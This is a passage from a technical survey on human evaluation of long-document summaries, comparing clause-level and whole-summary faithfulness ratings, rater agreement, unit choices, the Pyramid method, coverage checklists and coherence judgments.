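Different people used the two methods. The whole-summary raters for the stories had helped create the dataset. For the articles, Krishna and colleagues hired new whole-summary raters because judging clauses might have influenced the original ones. Two of the three new raters had doctorates in biomedical fields. The people who judged clauses were writers, editors and teachers who had scored at least 85 percent on a test with planted errors. People who can pass such a test may also give more consistent whole-summary ratings, but nobody in the experiment gave both kinds of judgment.

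Unit raters also got hints, which were source passages that a program had highlighted as likely evidence. The hints probably don't explain the narrower spread. Looking at the same passage could make raters agree more often, including on mistakes, but in a separate test with planted errors, Krishna and colleagues found slightly lower agreement with hints than without.

The difference in scales may matter more. The story raters could choose any number from 1 to 100, and two people with the same opinion may well pick 70 and 85. On the 0 to 5 scale, the smallest disagreement is a full step, worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a 4 and the third gives a 5, the standard deviation is already about 9 points. The average of 11.8 for PubMed therefore means most raters were about one step apart, even though they had five minutes per article to adjust their scores across its three summaries.

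This helps explain why the improvement was largest on SQuALITY, where the whole-summary ratings were most scattered. The unit scores had a similar spread for the stories (6.8) and the ordinary PubMed summaries (7.3). These scores varied more when the models couldn't copy, presumably because a reworded claim is harder to check than a copied one, but the whole-summary ratings did not.

Most of these objections don't apply to the narrower intervals for the metrics. A correlation doesn't change when all scores are compressed or stretched, so neither the choice of scale nor a general shrinking of the scores can explain why the intervals narrowed from 0.35 to 0.15. The unit scores must have contained less noise relative to the real differences between summaries. It is unclear whether the method or the raters caused this, because each method had only three raters per summary.

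Precise ratings can also mislead when the comparison is badly chosen. As with the original SQuALITY ratings, ROUGE seemed to match the new scores only because the sample included human-written summaries. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) reports that the correlation fell from 0.6 to −0.33 when those summaries were excluded.

### Tests with the same raters

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner experiment because the same people used both methods. Six hired physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, a third each from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer, alternating between the methods in batches. The answers are shorter than most long-document summaries, and the raters checked them against medical knowledge instead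 of a source.

For correctness, Randolph's kappa was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences. The higher agreement on sentences doesn't prove that the physicians became better at finding errors, although it seems to support Krishna and colleagues and can't come from averaging, since kappa compares individual verdicts. The average correctness score in the sentence condition was about 0.97 out of 1, so nearly all verdicts were the same. Raters who marked 97 percent of sentences as correct at random would get a Randolph's kappa of about 0.91.

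Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 for whole answers to 0.32 for sentences. Part of this drop could be the same effect in reverse, because relevance scores were lower and more mixed for sentences. The physicians also said single sentences were harder to judge when context mattered.

The two methods did not rank the writers alike:

| Writer | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
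|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The order is reversed, although some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked down the physicians' answers for being short, and that judging one sentence at a time prevented this. This is plausible, since a team of doctors prepared those answers as the dataset's reference. It also means that the agreement LongEval found between the two methods' rankings may not hold for systems that are closer in quality and differ in style.

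Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also used one pool of crowd workers for both kinds of judgment. Alpha was about 0.75 when workers checked for single facts, but only 0.27 when they scored a summary's overall similarity to the reference from 1 to 5, and 0.22 when they scored how well it covered the article. However, finding one fact in a summary of about 70 words is much easier than checking a clause against a 5,000-word story.

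In the same study, some workers scored the summaries without seeing the article. Across 12 systems, these scores correlated at 0.93 with the scores for coverage of the article, and the coverage scores correlated at 0.88 with summary length. Apparently the coverage scores mostly reflected which summaries the workers liked anyway, and they tended to like longer ones.

The whole-summary format alone does not explain this, because the 1 to 5 scores for similarity to the reference had a correlation of 0.76 with the fact-by-fact scores. A single overall score can therefore rank systems much as detailed checking does if raters have a short, definite text to compare with. Raters of long-document summaries have no such text and must rely on their memory of the source or search it.

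### What a single label hides

To find out whether a summary contains any error, a researcher can ask raters for one label for the whole summary or derive that label from judgments of its individual units. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues showed that single labels tend to be too lenient. Depending on the benchmark, 2 to 40 percent of the summaries that human raters had passed contained at least one sentence that all five model raters rejected. In most of the checked cases, the model raters were right.

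Deriving the label from unit verdicts has the opposite weakness. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 3 percent of faithful units. The average score of a flawless summary with 24 units then drops only from 100 to 97. But if one rejected unit makes the whole summary unfaithful, the rater will fail the flawless summary with a probability of $1 - 0.97^{24}$, or 52 percent. Under this strict rule, someone therefore needs to recheck each rejected unit.

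Agreement also tends to be poor when raters give a whole summary a single label. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, two procedures that used such labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 to 0.4. This was lower than for the study's other raters, which *STORYSUMM* attributes to the likely effect of the whole-summary format.

### Choosing a unit

Researchers who judge summaries piece by piece have used units of several sizes.

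| Unit | How researchers get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Split at full stops | One verdict has to cover several facts |
| Clause | Split at conjunctions and punctuation | Can lose its subject or its link to the next clause |
| Stand-alone claim | A model rewrites the summary as short statements | The model may drop or change something |
| Pyramid content unit | People extract it from several reference summaries | No fixed size; needs references |
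| Atomic content unit | People extract single facts from one reference summary | No workable definition of a single fact; needs a reference |

Unlike the other units, the two kinds of content unit are used to measure coverage. In the Pyramid method, people break human-written reference summaries into units of meaning smaller than a sentence, then check which of them occur in the system's summary. To measure faithfulness, people instead break the system's summary into units and look for each one in the source.

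*QAPyramid* (2024) criticizes Pyramid units as too loosely defined, so different people put different amounts of content into one unit. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tried to standardize them as atomic content units, each containing one fact and only the context needed to understand it. They wrote all the units themselves and concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. They argue that this doesn't harm comparisons, because every system's summary is checked against the same list.

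That defense doesn't work for faithfulness, where the units come from each summary. A ten-sentence summary with a single wrong name scores 90% when judged by sentence, 96% if the sentences are divided into 24 clauses, and 97.5% if a model turns them into 40 claims. Scores from studies with different units are therefore not comparable. Even within one study, a system can raise its score by writing long lists of simple facts, without making fewer errors.

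Sentences are still a common unit of judgment. *UniSumEval* (2024) uses them for faithfulness but switches to key facts for coverage, which models propose and people confirm. Sentences need no preparation and keep subjects, pronouns and causes together. But raters seem to treat a sentence much as they treat a whole summary. Zhang and colleagues compared human labels for sentences with model verdicts on the claims inside them. For every model and both datasets, the labels matched the average of the claim verdicts more closely than they matched the strict rule that one unsupported claim fails the sentence. A manual check confirmed that raters had passed some sentences containing unsupported claims.

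Smaller units make such a claim harder to overlook, but they can hide errors in how facts relate. An invented sentence about the Retief story might read, "Potter fired at Retief because Retief had knocked down Lemuel." Both events happen in the story, but Potter fired because he mistook Retief's vessel for a Flap-jack boat. A model that split the sentence into two stand-alone claims might produce two true statements and lose the false "because". Bologna and colleagues note a similar risk with medical dosages, where an error can lie in how two correct sentences relate.

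Pronouns are a more practical problem, because a clause such as "and told him to leave" can't be checked unless the rater knows who spoke to whom. Krishna and colleagues solved this by highlighting the clause within the full summary. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues showed the reference summary next to the list of facts. Stand-alone claims replace the pronoun with a name, which is convenient for the rater, but if the model inserts the wrong name, the rater will reject a claim that isn't in the summary.

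*On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) had people rate content units written by a language model and by humans on how well formed they were, how much they described and whether they contained invented details. The two kinds were rated about equally. But the human-written units gave substantially better results for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts, so the rating criteria evidently missed something that affects scoring.

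If the units are fixed in advance, raters at least don't have to agree on where each one ends. In Chu and colleagues' study of medical abstracts, two people marked the evidence for short summaries. They largely agreed on which sentences to mark (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), but agreed less on which phrases to mark within those sentences (0.64). Chu and colleagues attribute this to differing opinions about where a phrase begins and ends.

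No way of splitting a summary removes real ambiguity. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses detailed labels for sentences in model-written summaries, with separate labels for explicit and implicit support, but still adds a category for sentences whose correct label depends on how they are read.

Judging individual claims probably catches more errors than judging whole sentences, since an acceptable sentence often conceals an unsupported claim. Whether it also improves agreement between raters of long summaries is an open question, as Krishna and colleagues compared clauses only with whole summaries. Highlighting clauses in context is a reasonable compromise because each clause is small enough to expose a single false detail, and the rater can still see connecting words such as "because".

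### Comparisons and rankings

Raters can also avoid the vagueness of scales by comparing summaries with each other. A strict rater might score two summaries 50 and 60 while a lenient one scores them 80 and 90, but both would prefer the second.

Raters also disagree on comparisons, even when the source is short. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit post summaries, hired raters chose the same summary as the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Since chance agreement would be 50 percent, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.46. The posts took about a minute to read, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from forgetting the source. This level of disagreement is a rough baseline for overall preferences, which mix accuracy with coverage and style.

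Comparing every pair among six summaries takes 15 judgments. Best-worst scaling takes fewer because raters pick only the best and the worst of a small group. If a rater shown summaries A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, that settles five of the six pairs, all except B against C. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) tested the method on the emotional tone of words and phrases. Best-worst scaling with three judgments per term was as reliable as a rating scale with ten.

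Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, applied the method to faithfulness. Crowd workers judged four models' summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets. The table shows alpha for single summaries, and then the correlation between the models' average scores in two independent halves of the ratings.

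| Format | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of 5 points | 0.04 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.93 |
| Scale of 10 points | 0.13 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| Best and worst, plus size of the gap | 0.29 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, most summaries got a 4 or a 5, so the five-point scale barely separated the systems, but workers who had to pick the best and worst summaries still found differences. On XSum, where the models made more errors and differed more, the scale worked about as well as best-worst choices. The split-half correlations are based on only four systems, so one system's score can change them a lot.

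Scale ratings were also unstable over time. When 43 of the workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale, nearly the gap between a good summary and a perfect one.

Steen and Markert found ranking more reliable than a seven-point scale for coherence but less reliable for repetition. Their raters ranked five news summaries from best to worst, without ties. For coherence, alpha was 0.43 with rankings and 0.22 with the scale, and ranking took less working time to reach the same reliability. For repetition, alpha was 0.18 with rankings and 0.27 with the scale. Most of the summaries had no repetition, so raters had to rank equally good texts in an arbitrary order.

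Tang and colleagues found that comparison helped most where the summaries were similar, which seems to contradict this result. The results probably differ because the CNN/DailyMail summaries did vary in accuracy, but by less than one step on the scale. Forcing raters to choose brings out small differences but produces noise when there are none. Allowing ties would reduce that noise.

None of these experiments used long sources. To decide which of two summaries of a long source is more faithful, a careful rater has to check every unit in both, about 48 for a pair of SQuALITY summaries, but reports only a single choice. Recording the 48 verdicts instead would preserve that detail and still let a researcher work out the choice. A rater who skips the checking will choose by impression, which for crowd workers may mean largely by length.

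### Summaries by current models

Krishna and colleagues' models made many errors, far more than current ones do. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with long summaries by recent models. The closest evidence from 2025 concerns automatic evaluation. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested automatic evaluators on four datasets of long documents, with summaries from older systems and commercial language models. Detailed continuous scores measured the evaluators' abilities more reliably than a division into faithful and unfaithful. The datasets differed in how well an evaluator's performance on sentences matched its performance on whole summaries.

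Whole-summary formats remain in use. In their 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues asked raters to verify every claim before giving a single faithfulness score. Raters who follow these instructions put in most of the effort that unit-level judgment requires, but the study keeps only the overall score. The raters who compared pairs of summaries for *LLM-ReSum* first had to reach a kappa above 0.70 on practice tasks, and one in ten of their later comparisons was a hidden check with an obvious answer.

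When summaries are very accurate, raters using a five-point scale are likely to give nearly all of them a 4 or a 5, as Tang and colleagues saw on CNN/DailyMail. Unit verdicts can show smaller differences between accurate systems, but they need a large sample. Suppose each summary has 24 units, and the source supports 98 percent of one system's units and 97 percent of another's. Even if raters made no mistakes and errors in the summaries fell at random, it would take about 80 summaries from each system before the gap of one percentage point exceeded the 95 percent margin of error.

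## Judging omissions, emphasis and coherence

Even accurate verdicts on units cover only what a summary states. Suppose a summary of the Retief story reported that settlers sit around a campfire, that Flap-jacks look like old blankets, and that a Jaq leader talks over dinner in the desert. All three statements are true, so the summary's faithfulness score would be 100 percent, but its readers wouldn't learn that there is a war or that Retief has come to stop it. A missing event has no unit, so it can't lower the average. A system could even raise its score by leaving out everything it might get wrong.

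A rater has to know that an event happened and that it mattered to notice that it is missing. Raters don't gain that knowledge by looking up the evidence for each claim, because they read only the passages the summary already covers.

### Comments from people who had read the book

Kim and colleagues could ask about omissions because their raters had read the books. After each rater judged a summary's claims, they asked for a written comment on the whole summary, covering any major omissions, misplaced emphasis and mistakes in the order of events. They then sorted the 130 comments by the problems raised. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that drew each kind of comment.

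| Model | Omissions | Too much emphasis on something | Wrong order of events | Praised as comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 21% | 33% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 19% | 46% | 38% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 46% | 62% | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 35% | 36% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 31% | 50% | 15% |

Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims, yet raters complained about omissions in its summaries no more often than in GPT-4's. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally faithful, but raters complained about omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

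Raters complained of missing events in 33 to 65 percent of summaries, depending on the model, and of missing details about characters, events or objects in 17 to 38 percent. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in six of their 26 summaries. Raters also noted missing relationships and themes.

These percentages are probably too low, because raters may have noticed omissions they didn't mention. The shortest comment was only six tokens long. Kim and colleagues also recorded only whether a summary had a given type of omission, so one missing event counts the same as ten. The raters saw each summary as a list of claims written by a model, which could create an apparent omission by leaving something out. That can't explain many complaints, though, because in a check of 20 summaries, the lists left out 3.8 percent of the sentences, most of them generic.

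Raters also had no fixed idea of how complete a summary should be. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of summaries criticized for omissions and the share praised for comprehensiveness add up to more than 100 percent, so at least three summaries received both comments. Both can be fair, since a summary of about 400 words has to leave out nearly all of a novel. The omission figures therefore depend on what each reader expected to find.

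Checking a summary claim by claim also misses problems of emphasis. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much space to the book's ending at the expense of its beginning, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. Both models received very long stretches of text at once, often the whole book, while the other three summarized short chunks and merged the results. Material from the front or back of the book, such as the acknowledgments, affected 19 to 35 percent of the summaries by every model except Claude. One summary described whom the author thanks, which may be accurate but has nothing to do with the plot.

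Kim and colleagues generated all of these summaries in February 2024, and no one seems to have collected similar comments on book summaries by current models. The closest newer figures are Liu and colleagues' five-point ratings of informativeness. On a small set of Chinese web novels, the human-written summaries led the average of five 2026 models by 0.40 points. The lead grew to 0.45 for newly commissioned summaries, which the models could not have seen in training. A preference for longer texts probably does not explain the lead, because the human summaries were generally shorter.

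Asking the models to look for their own omissions helped little. Across five datasets, human summaries won 71 percent of comparisons on informativeness. They still won 69 percent when each model first checked its draft for missing key claims and errors and then revised it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models tended to delete uncertain content while revising, which would offset some of what they added. These scores show that current models still cover less than human writers do, but not which events or characters the models omit.

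### Checking a summary against a list

A rater can judge coverage more systematically with a list of what the summary should contain. Someone who knows the source has to write the list, but the rater then only has to check the summary for each item.

Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues used lists of questions to judge summaries in *LCFO*, their 2024 collection of long documents and summaries. Professional writers read 252 documents of about 5,000 words each, summarized them, and wrote at least 13 to 15 questions with answers per document. Three other people then decided whether a summary contained enough information to answer each question. As with faithfulness, they counted heavily implied answers as well as stated ones. The questions reflect one writer's view of what matters, and Costa-jussà and colleagues found it difficult to define a "core" idea for their writers.

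If the source's author wrote a summary, it can serve as the list of main ideas. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, argued that the author is probably the best person to summarize a document. They had three people estimate what percentage of the main ideas in the reference summary also appeared in a model's summary. The raters scored 204 summaries of scientific papers and 204 of government reports. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59 with scores grouped into steps of 25 percentage points.

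Koh and colleagues gave some models the beginning of the document and others a selection of sentences that overlapped most with the reference summary. The models given selected sentences usually scored higher on relevance (meaning coverage of the reference) but often made more factual errors, perhaps because the sentences didn't form a coherent text. The higher relevance is partly built in, since the reference determined the selection, but the additional errors are not. Studies therefore need to measure coverage and faithfulness separately.

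A single reference summary is a risky standard, because another good writer would have chosen different content. Nenkova and Passonneau report in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* that raters at the 2003 Document Understanding Conference scored each news summary by how much of one human-written summary it covered. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. Human writers scored well on some sets of articles and badly on others, with no visible pattern.

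### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau's solution, the Pyramid method, uses several reference summaries of the same source and weights each piece of content by how many of them include it. In one example, four people summarized news about the bombing of a plane over Lockerbie. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused, so this has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so the year has a weight of 3. The method is named for the shape that the weights usually form, with a few pieces of content at the top that every writer mentioned and many at the bottom that only one did.

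To score a new summary, a rater finds its units in the pyramid and adds up their weights. The score is

$$P = \frac{\sum_i i\,D_i}{\text{Max}}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of the summary's units that have weight *i*, and Max is the highest total that the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible summary with four units contains both of the top units and any two from the next level, for a total of 14. Six different summaries fit that description, and the method treats them all as equally good. A summary with one unit of weight 4, one of weight 3, one of weight 1 and one that no reference mentions totals 8 and scores 0.57. Four true facts that no reference mentions score 0.

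This score still doesn't penalize brevity. A summary consisting of a single unit of weight 4 scores 1, because no unit has a higher weight. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown therefore added a version in *The Pyramid Method* (2007) that calculates Max from the average number of units in the reference summaries. If that average is six, Max is 20, so the one-unit summary scores 0.2 and the four-unit summary scores 0.4. In a 2005 comparison of summarizers, this version separated the systems better and was less sensitive to raters' mistakes. It also takes less work, because the rater doesn't have to divide up content that matches nothing in the pyramid.

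Most of the effort goes into preparing the pyramid. Several people have to read the source and write summaries, and someone has to decide which phrases in them mean the same thing. Nenkova and Passonneau each matched the phrases independently for one set of four summaries and reached an alpha of 0.81. When they scored four summaries with each of the two resulting pyramids, the scores differed by at most 0.08. They had designed the method themselves, so other people might agree less.

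"Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization: The Pyramid Method" found that stable scores require at least five reference summaries. With only one, a summary's score could change by as much as 0.5 depending on which reference was used. These were 100-word summaries of news, and longer summaries may need a different number. For a novel that takes 5 to 11 hours to read, five writers would spend a total of 25 to 55 hours reading before they wrote anything. The expense makes sense only if many systems summarize the same book, because one pyramid can be used to score all their summaries.

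### Arguments in legal opinions

In court opinions, the structure of the argument helps identify what matters. Annotators can label the sentences that state an issue, give a reason or announce a conclusion. Elaraby and Litman (2026) report in *ARC* that, in a collection of 1,049 opinions, these sentences make up 8 percent of the text but 67 percent of the human-written summaries.

In a 2024 study, Elaraby, Xu and colleagues had two legal experts rate how well 90 summaries covered the important arguments, on a four-point scale. The experts' agreement was 0.46 on a version of kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Elaraby and Litman later dropped the three summaries on which the experts had differed by more than one point, which raised kappa to 0.605. A similar study would probably find agreement closer to 0.46, because the higher figure excludes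 the largest disagreements. Elaraby and Litman know of no other human ratings of coverage at this level of detail.

For their larger comparison, Elaraby and Litman used models instead of experts as raters. GPT-4o divided each important argument into facts, and a model classified each one as stated, omitted or misstated in the summary. Eight fairly small open models wrote the summaries. They omitted 28 to 56 percent of the facts in legal opinions and misstated 2 to 6 percent. In scientific articles, they omitted 33 to 50 percent and misstated about 1 percent or less. Most of the problems were therefore omissions, which a study measuring only faithfulness would have missed.

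The human-written legal summaries scored 0.98 out of 1 for coverage, against about 0.72 for the best models. Much of this lead may be circular, because the arguments that counted as important appear to come from the human summaries. For the scientific articles, where annotators had rated the importance of each sentence separately, the human summaries scored 0.84 and the best model 0.80. The two were nearly equal when a different model did the rating. Part of the difference may also be due to the sources, since arguments are much easier to find in the scientific articles.

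### Weighting units by importance

Elaraby and Litman average the coverage of each argument, so every argument has the same weight however many facts it contains. In one of their examples, a summary of an opinion about a search warrant covers one of three facts about the issue, one of three about the reason, and all the facts about the conclusion, for a score of 0.56. Counting the eight listed facts equally would give 0.50. Under either rule, omitting that the case involved an attempted robbery lowers the score as much as omitting that someone applied a test.

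Equal weights are just as questionable for faithfulness, where a minor character's wrong name costs as much as a wrong ending. A weighted score would distinguish them:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of unit *i*, and $v_i$ is its verdict, 1 or 0, as in the unweighted score. Suppose a summary has 20 units, and the ending has a weight of 5 while every other unit has a weight of 1. The wrong name alone then lowers the score to 96 percent, and the wrong ending alone lowers it to 79 percent. Without weights, either error alone would lower it to 95 percent.

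Pyramid weights alone can't serve as the $w_i$, because an invented event appears in none of the reference summaries. Its weight would be 0, so the error would not affect the score. Someone would have to judge how important the event would be if it were true, or how badly it would mislead a reader.

The weight given to accurate content depends heavily on whose summaries serve as references. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 different content units in sets of four 100-word summaries, and about 60 in sets of ten. One summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references, because it included three of the four facts that all three writers had mentioned. It scored 0.52 against nine references. Most writers considered several facts important that few of the first three had included, such as the collapse of rescue talks with another airline.

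Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that counting references also assumes the writers are equally good at choosing content, and they note that even the same person may select different sentences on different occasions. A clear purpose probably reduces this variation. The SQuALITY summaries, for example, answer a specific question about the story, which makes much of the plot irrelevant, whereas raters judging a general summary of a novel have no such question to guide them.

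People who agree on the order of importance may still disagree on how much weight each unit should get. Suppose summary A has one unit of weight 4 and one of weight 1, while summary B has two of weight 3. B scores higher, by 6 to 5. If each level of the pyramid instead counted twice as much as the one below, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, A would score higher, by 9 to 8. Nenkova and colleagues used the number of references as the weight because it seemed most natural, and they say the method also works with other weights. Researchers who use weights can also report the unweighted score, so readers can see whether the weights change the ranking.

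### Coherence without the book

Coherence is much cheaper to judge because the rater doesn't need the source. For Chang and colleagues' study of 100 books, GPT-4 wrote two summaries of each book, one by summarizing chunks separately and merging the results, and the other by updating a running summary chunk by chunk. Four experienced proofreaders each took the summaries of 25 books. They marked confusing passages, wrote questions about them, and linked passages that contributed to the same problem. Evaluating the 200 summaries took about 100 hours and cost $3,000, or $15 per summary.

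Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,193 marked problems into eight types. The table gives the number per 100 sentences.

| Problem | Merged summaries | Updated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, object or place | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Unexplained event | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Repetition | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Detail with no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
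| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faulty or ambiguous language | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Only one person rated each summary, so there are no agreement figures. Chang and colleagues instead showed a sample of the marked passages and questions to raters who had not worked on those books. These raters agreed that the passage was confusing in 79.7 percent of cases. This figure may be too high, because reading someone else's question can make a passage seem more confusing. The check also doesn't measure how many problems the first rater missed, and earlier studies had found that people miss many errors when they mark machine-written text in detail.

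The first three rows of the table are omissions of a kind, and they make up more than half of the problems. A rater can spot them because the summary leaves a visible gap. When a summary mentions "a mysterious man" who introduces the hero to a new doctrine, the rater wonders who he is. If the summary left him out entirely, the rater would have nothing to ask about and the coherence rating would improve, even if he is central to the book.

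Irrelevant details are equally hard to identify from the summary alone. One rater questioned the significance of a chaotic chase on a pier. The chase may be trivial, or it may be a turning point whose consequences the summary fails to explain. Only someone who had read the book could say whether the summarizer should cut the chase or explain its consequences.

The two methods of summarizing also show that more coherent summaries can be less detailed. The merged summaries had fewer problems of almost every type than the updated ones, but they were also less detailed, and raters sometimes preferred the extra detail. The raters' overall preferences did not correlate with an automatic coherence score that Chang and colleagues had modeled on the marked problems.

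## How ratings change when raters read only part of the source

Long sources take so much time to read that researchers have let raters judge faithfulness and coverage by searching for keywords, reading highlighted passages, or reading a shorter text written by a model. With each of these shortcuts, raters miss some errors and mistake some correct statements for errors.

| What the rater reads | Errors that are easy to miss | Correct statements that may look wrong |
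|---|---|---|
| The whole source | Small changes to details the rater remembers poorly | Details the rater has forgotten |
| Parts found by skimming or keyword search | Claims that an unread scene contradicts | Claims that the source words differently |
| Highlighted or cited passages | Claims that fit the passage but not its context | Claims whose evidence lies elsewhere |
| A condensed source | Mistakes and omissions in the condensed text | Details that the condensed text leaves out |
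| Nothing | Plausible inventions and nearly all omissions | True statements that sound strange |

### Why rejecting takes more reading than confirming

One passage is usually enough to confirm a true unit. If raters read the passages in random order, they will find it after reading half the source on average. If they need two scenes, as with the claim that the Jaqs took humans for fellow sportsmen, they will have to read two thirds on average. But to reject an invented event, they have to check the whole text, because any unread page might contain it.

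Some false units are easier to reject because a passage contradicts them. If a summary of the Retief story says that Lemuel shot at Retief on arrival, a rater can reject the claim by reading the scene in which Potter fires the bullet. But a rater would have to check the whole story to reject a claim that Retief wrote a letter to his sister, because no single scene contradicts it.

Raters who stop early without finding any evidence can either reject the unit or give it the benefit of the doubt. Suppose they reject it. If a share *q* of the units is true, and raters find the evidence for a true unit with probability *s*, then the share of their rejections that are mistaken is

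$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)}$$

This assumes that they never accept a false unit.

| True units in the summary | Mistaken rejections if raters find 95% of the evidence | If they find 80% | If they find 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 32% | 48% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 78% |
| 98% | 71% | 91% | 95% |

Incomplete searching distorts ratings most when summaries are good, because more of their units are accurate and can be wrongly marked as unsupported. Counting unconfirmed units as accurate avoids these errors, but it also accepts every fabricated unit that raters haven't seen contradicted.

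### Full reading, skimming and keyword search

Krishna and colleagues asked five of their unit raters whether highlighted passages would have been enough to judge the summaries. Three said no, and two said the passages were sometimes enough for the SQuALITY stories. Krishna and colleagues write that almost all of the raters thought it necessary to read the entire source, which is slightly stronger than these answers. One rater had started by skimming but found it easier to read the whole document first.

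Reading the full source adds a modest amount of time per unit, because raters judge many units after one reading. A story that takes 20 to 40 minutes to read adds 50 to 100 seconds to each of 24 units, or only 17 to 33 seconds per unit if the same person judges three summaries of it. Raters who have read the whole story also recognize many true statements immediately. One rater said that in fairly accurate summaries, it was often enough to read a unit and remember that it was correct. The highlights then helped to find the relevant passage or recall a detail.

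Searching is useful even after reading, because raters who rely on memory can overlook a changed name or reject a detail they have forgotten. Four of the five raters used keyword search, and the fifth used it only for the PubMed articles. They searched especially when a unit seemed wrong, because they had to look beyond the highlighted passages before rejecting it. Search worked well for names but less well for emotions and words with synonyms. A rater who searches the Retief story for "regret" might find nothing and reject the claim that Potter regretted shooting at Retief, even though Potter apologizes for it.

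Searching the source without reading it first is riskier, as a study of hotel advertising suggests. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), crowd workers checked "highlights", short model-written statements promoting a hotel, against the hotel's description. One highlight correctly recommended shopping at the Mall of the Emirates, which the description said was a five-minute walk away. A worker who overlooked that sentence could have thought the highlight was made up.

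The workers marked errors in 496 highlights, with two workers per highlight. In-house experts then checked 60 of the marks, 20 for each of three error types, and found no error in the marked text in 32 cases. False alarms were more common when the descriptions were longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use keyword search.

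This problem did not show up as lower agreement between the workers. Their marks overlapped slightly more for the longer descriptions (F1 of 0.34) than for the shorter ones (0.28). Pairs of workers may often have overlooked the same sentence.

Inattention, as well as length, may have caused the false alarms, because only 24 percent of the workers passed both attention checks. One check was a highlight describing views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. More careful raters would probably have made fewer mistakes with the longer descriptions too. But evidence would be harder to find in a 5,000-word story, which is presumably much longer than a hotel description.

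### Highlighted passages

Earlier advice to use highlights came from work on short news articles. In *HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019), crowd workers highlighted the important content of each article, and other people rated summaries against the highlighted article. Workers need to highlight each article only once, and raters can use the same highlights to judge summaries from any number of systems. *HighRES* reports high agreement between raters.

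Unlike hints, which point to possible evidence for a particular unit, these highlights mark what a summary should cover. News articles are also short, averaging about 440 and 800 words in two common datasets, so a poor highlight wastes little of the rater's time.

Finding the right passages in a long source is difficult. Krishna and colleagues took 125 units from human-written SQuALITY summaries, marked the story sentences that best supported them, and tested how well eight programs could find those sentences. The best program, SuperPAL, had the marked sentence among its top three results 61 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the runner-up. With ten results, SuperPAL's figure rose to 77 percent. Raters who saw only its top three results would miss the best evidence for about 39 percent of true units, although another sentence might sometimes be enough.

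Krishna and colleagues then tested whether hints help raters detect errors. They altered 50 units in human-written summaries by changing a name or turning a statement into its opposite, and left another 50 unaltered. They adjusted the text around each altered unit so the summary didn't contradict itself. Raters worked without hints, with up to five passages from SuperPAL, or with passages the researchers had selected by hand. No rater saw the same summary under more than one condition.

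| | No hints | Automatic hints | Hand-made hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median seconds per unit | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Median seconds per unit, first five units | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Hints did not improve accuracy or agreement. SuperPAL's mistakes can't fully explain this, because the hand-made hints didn't help either. But there were only 100 units. If each counts once, an accuracy of 92 percent has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

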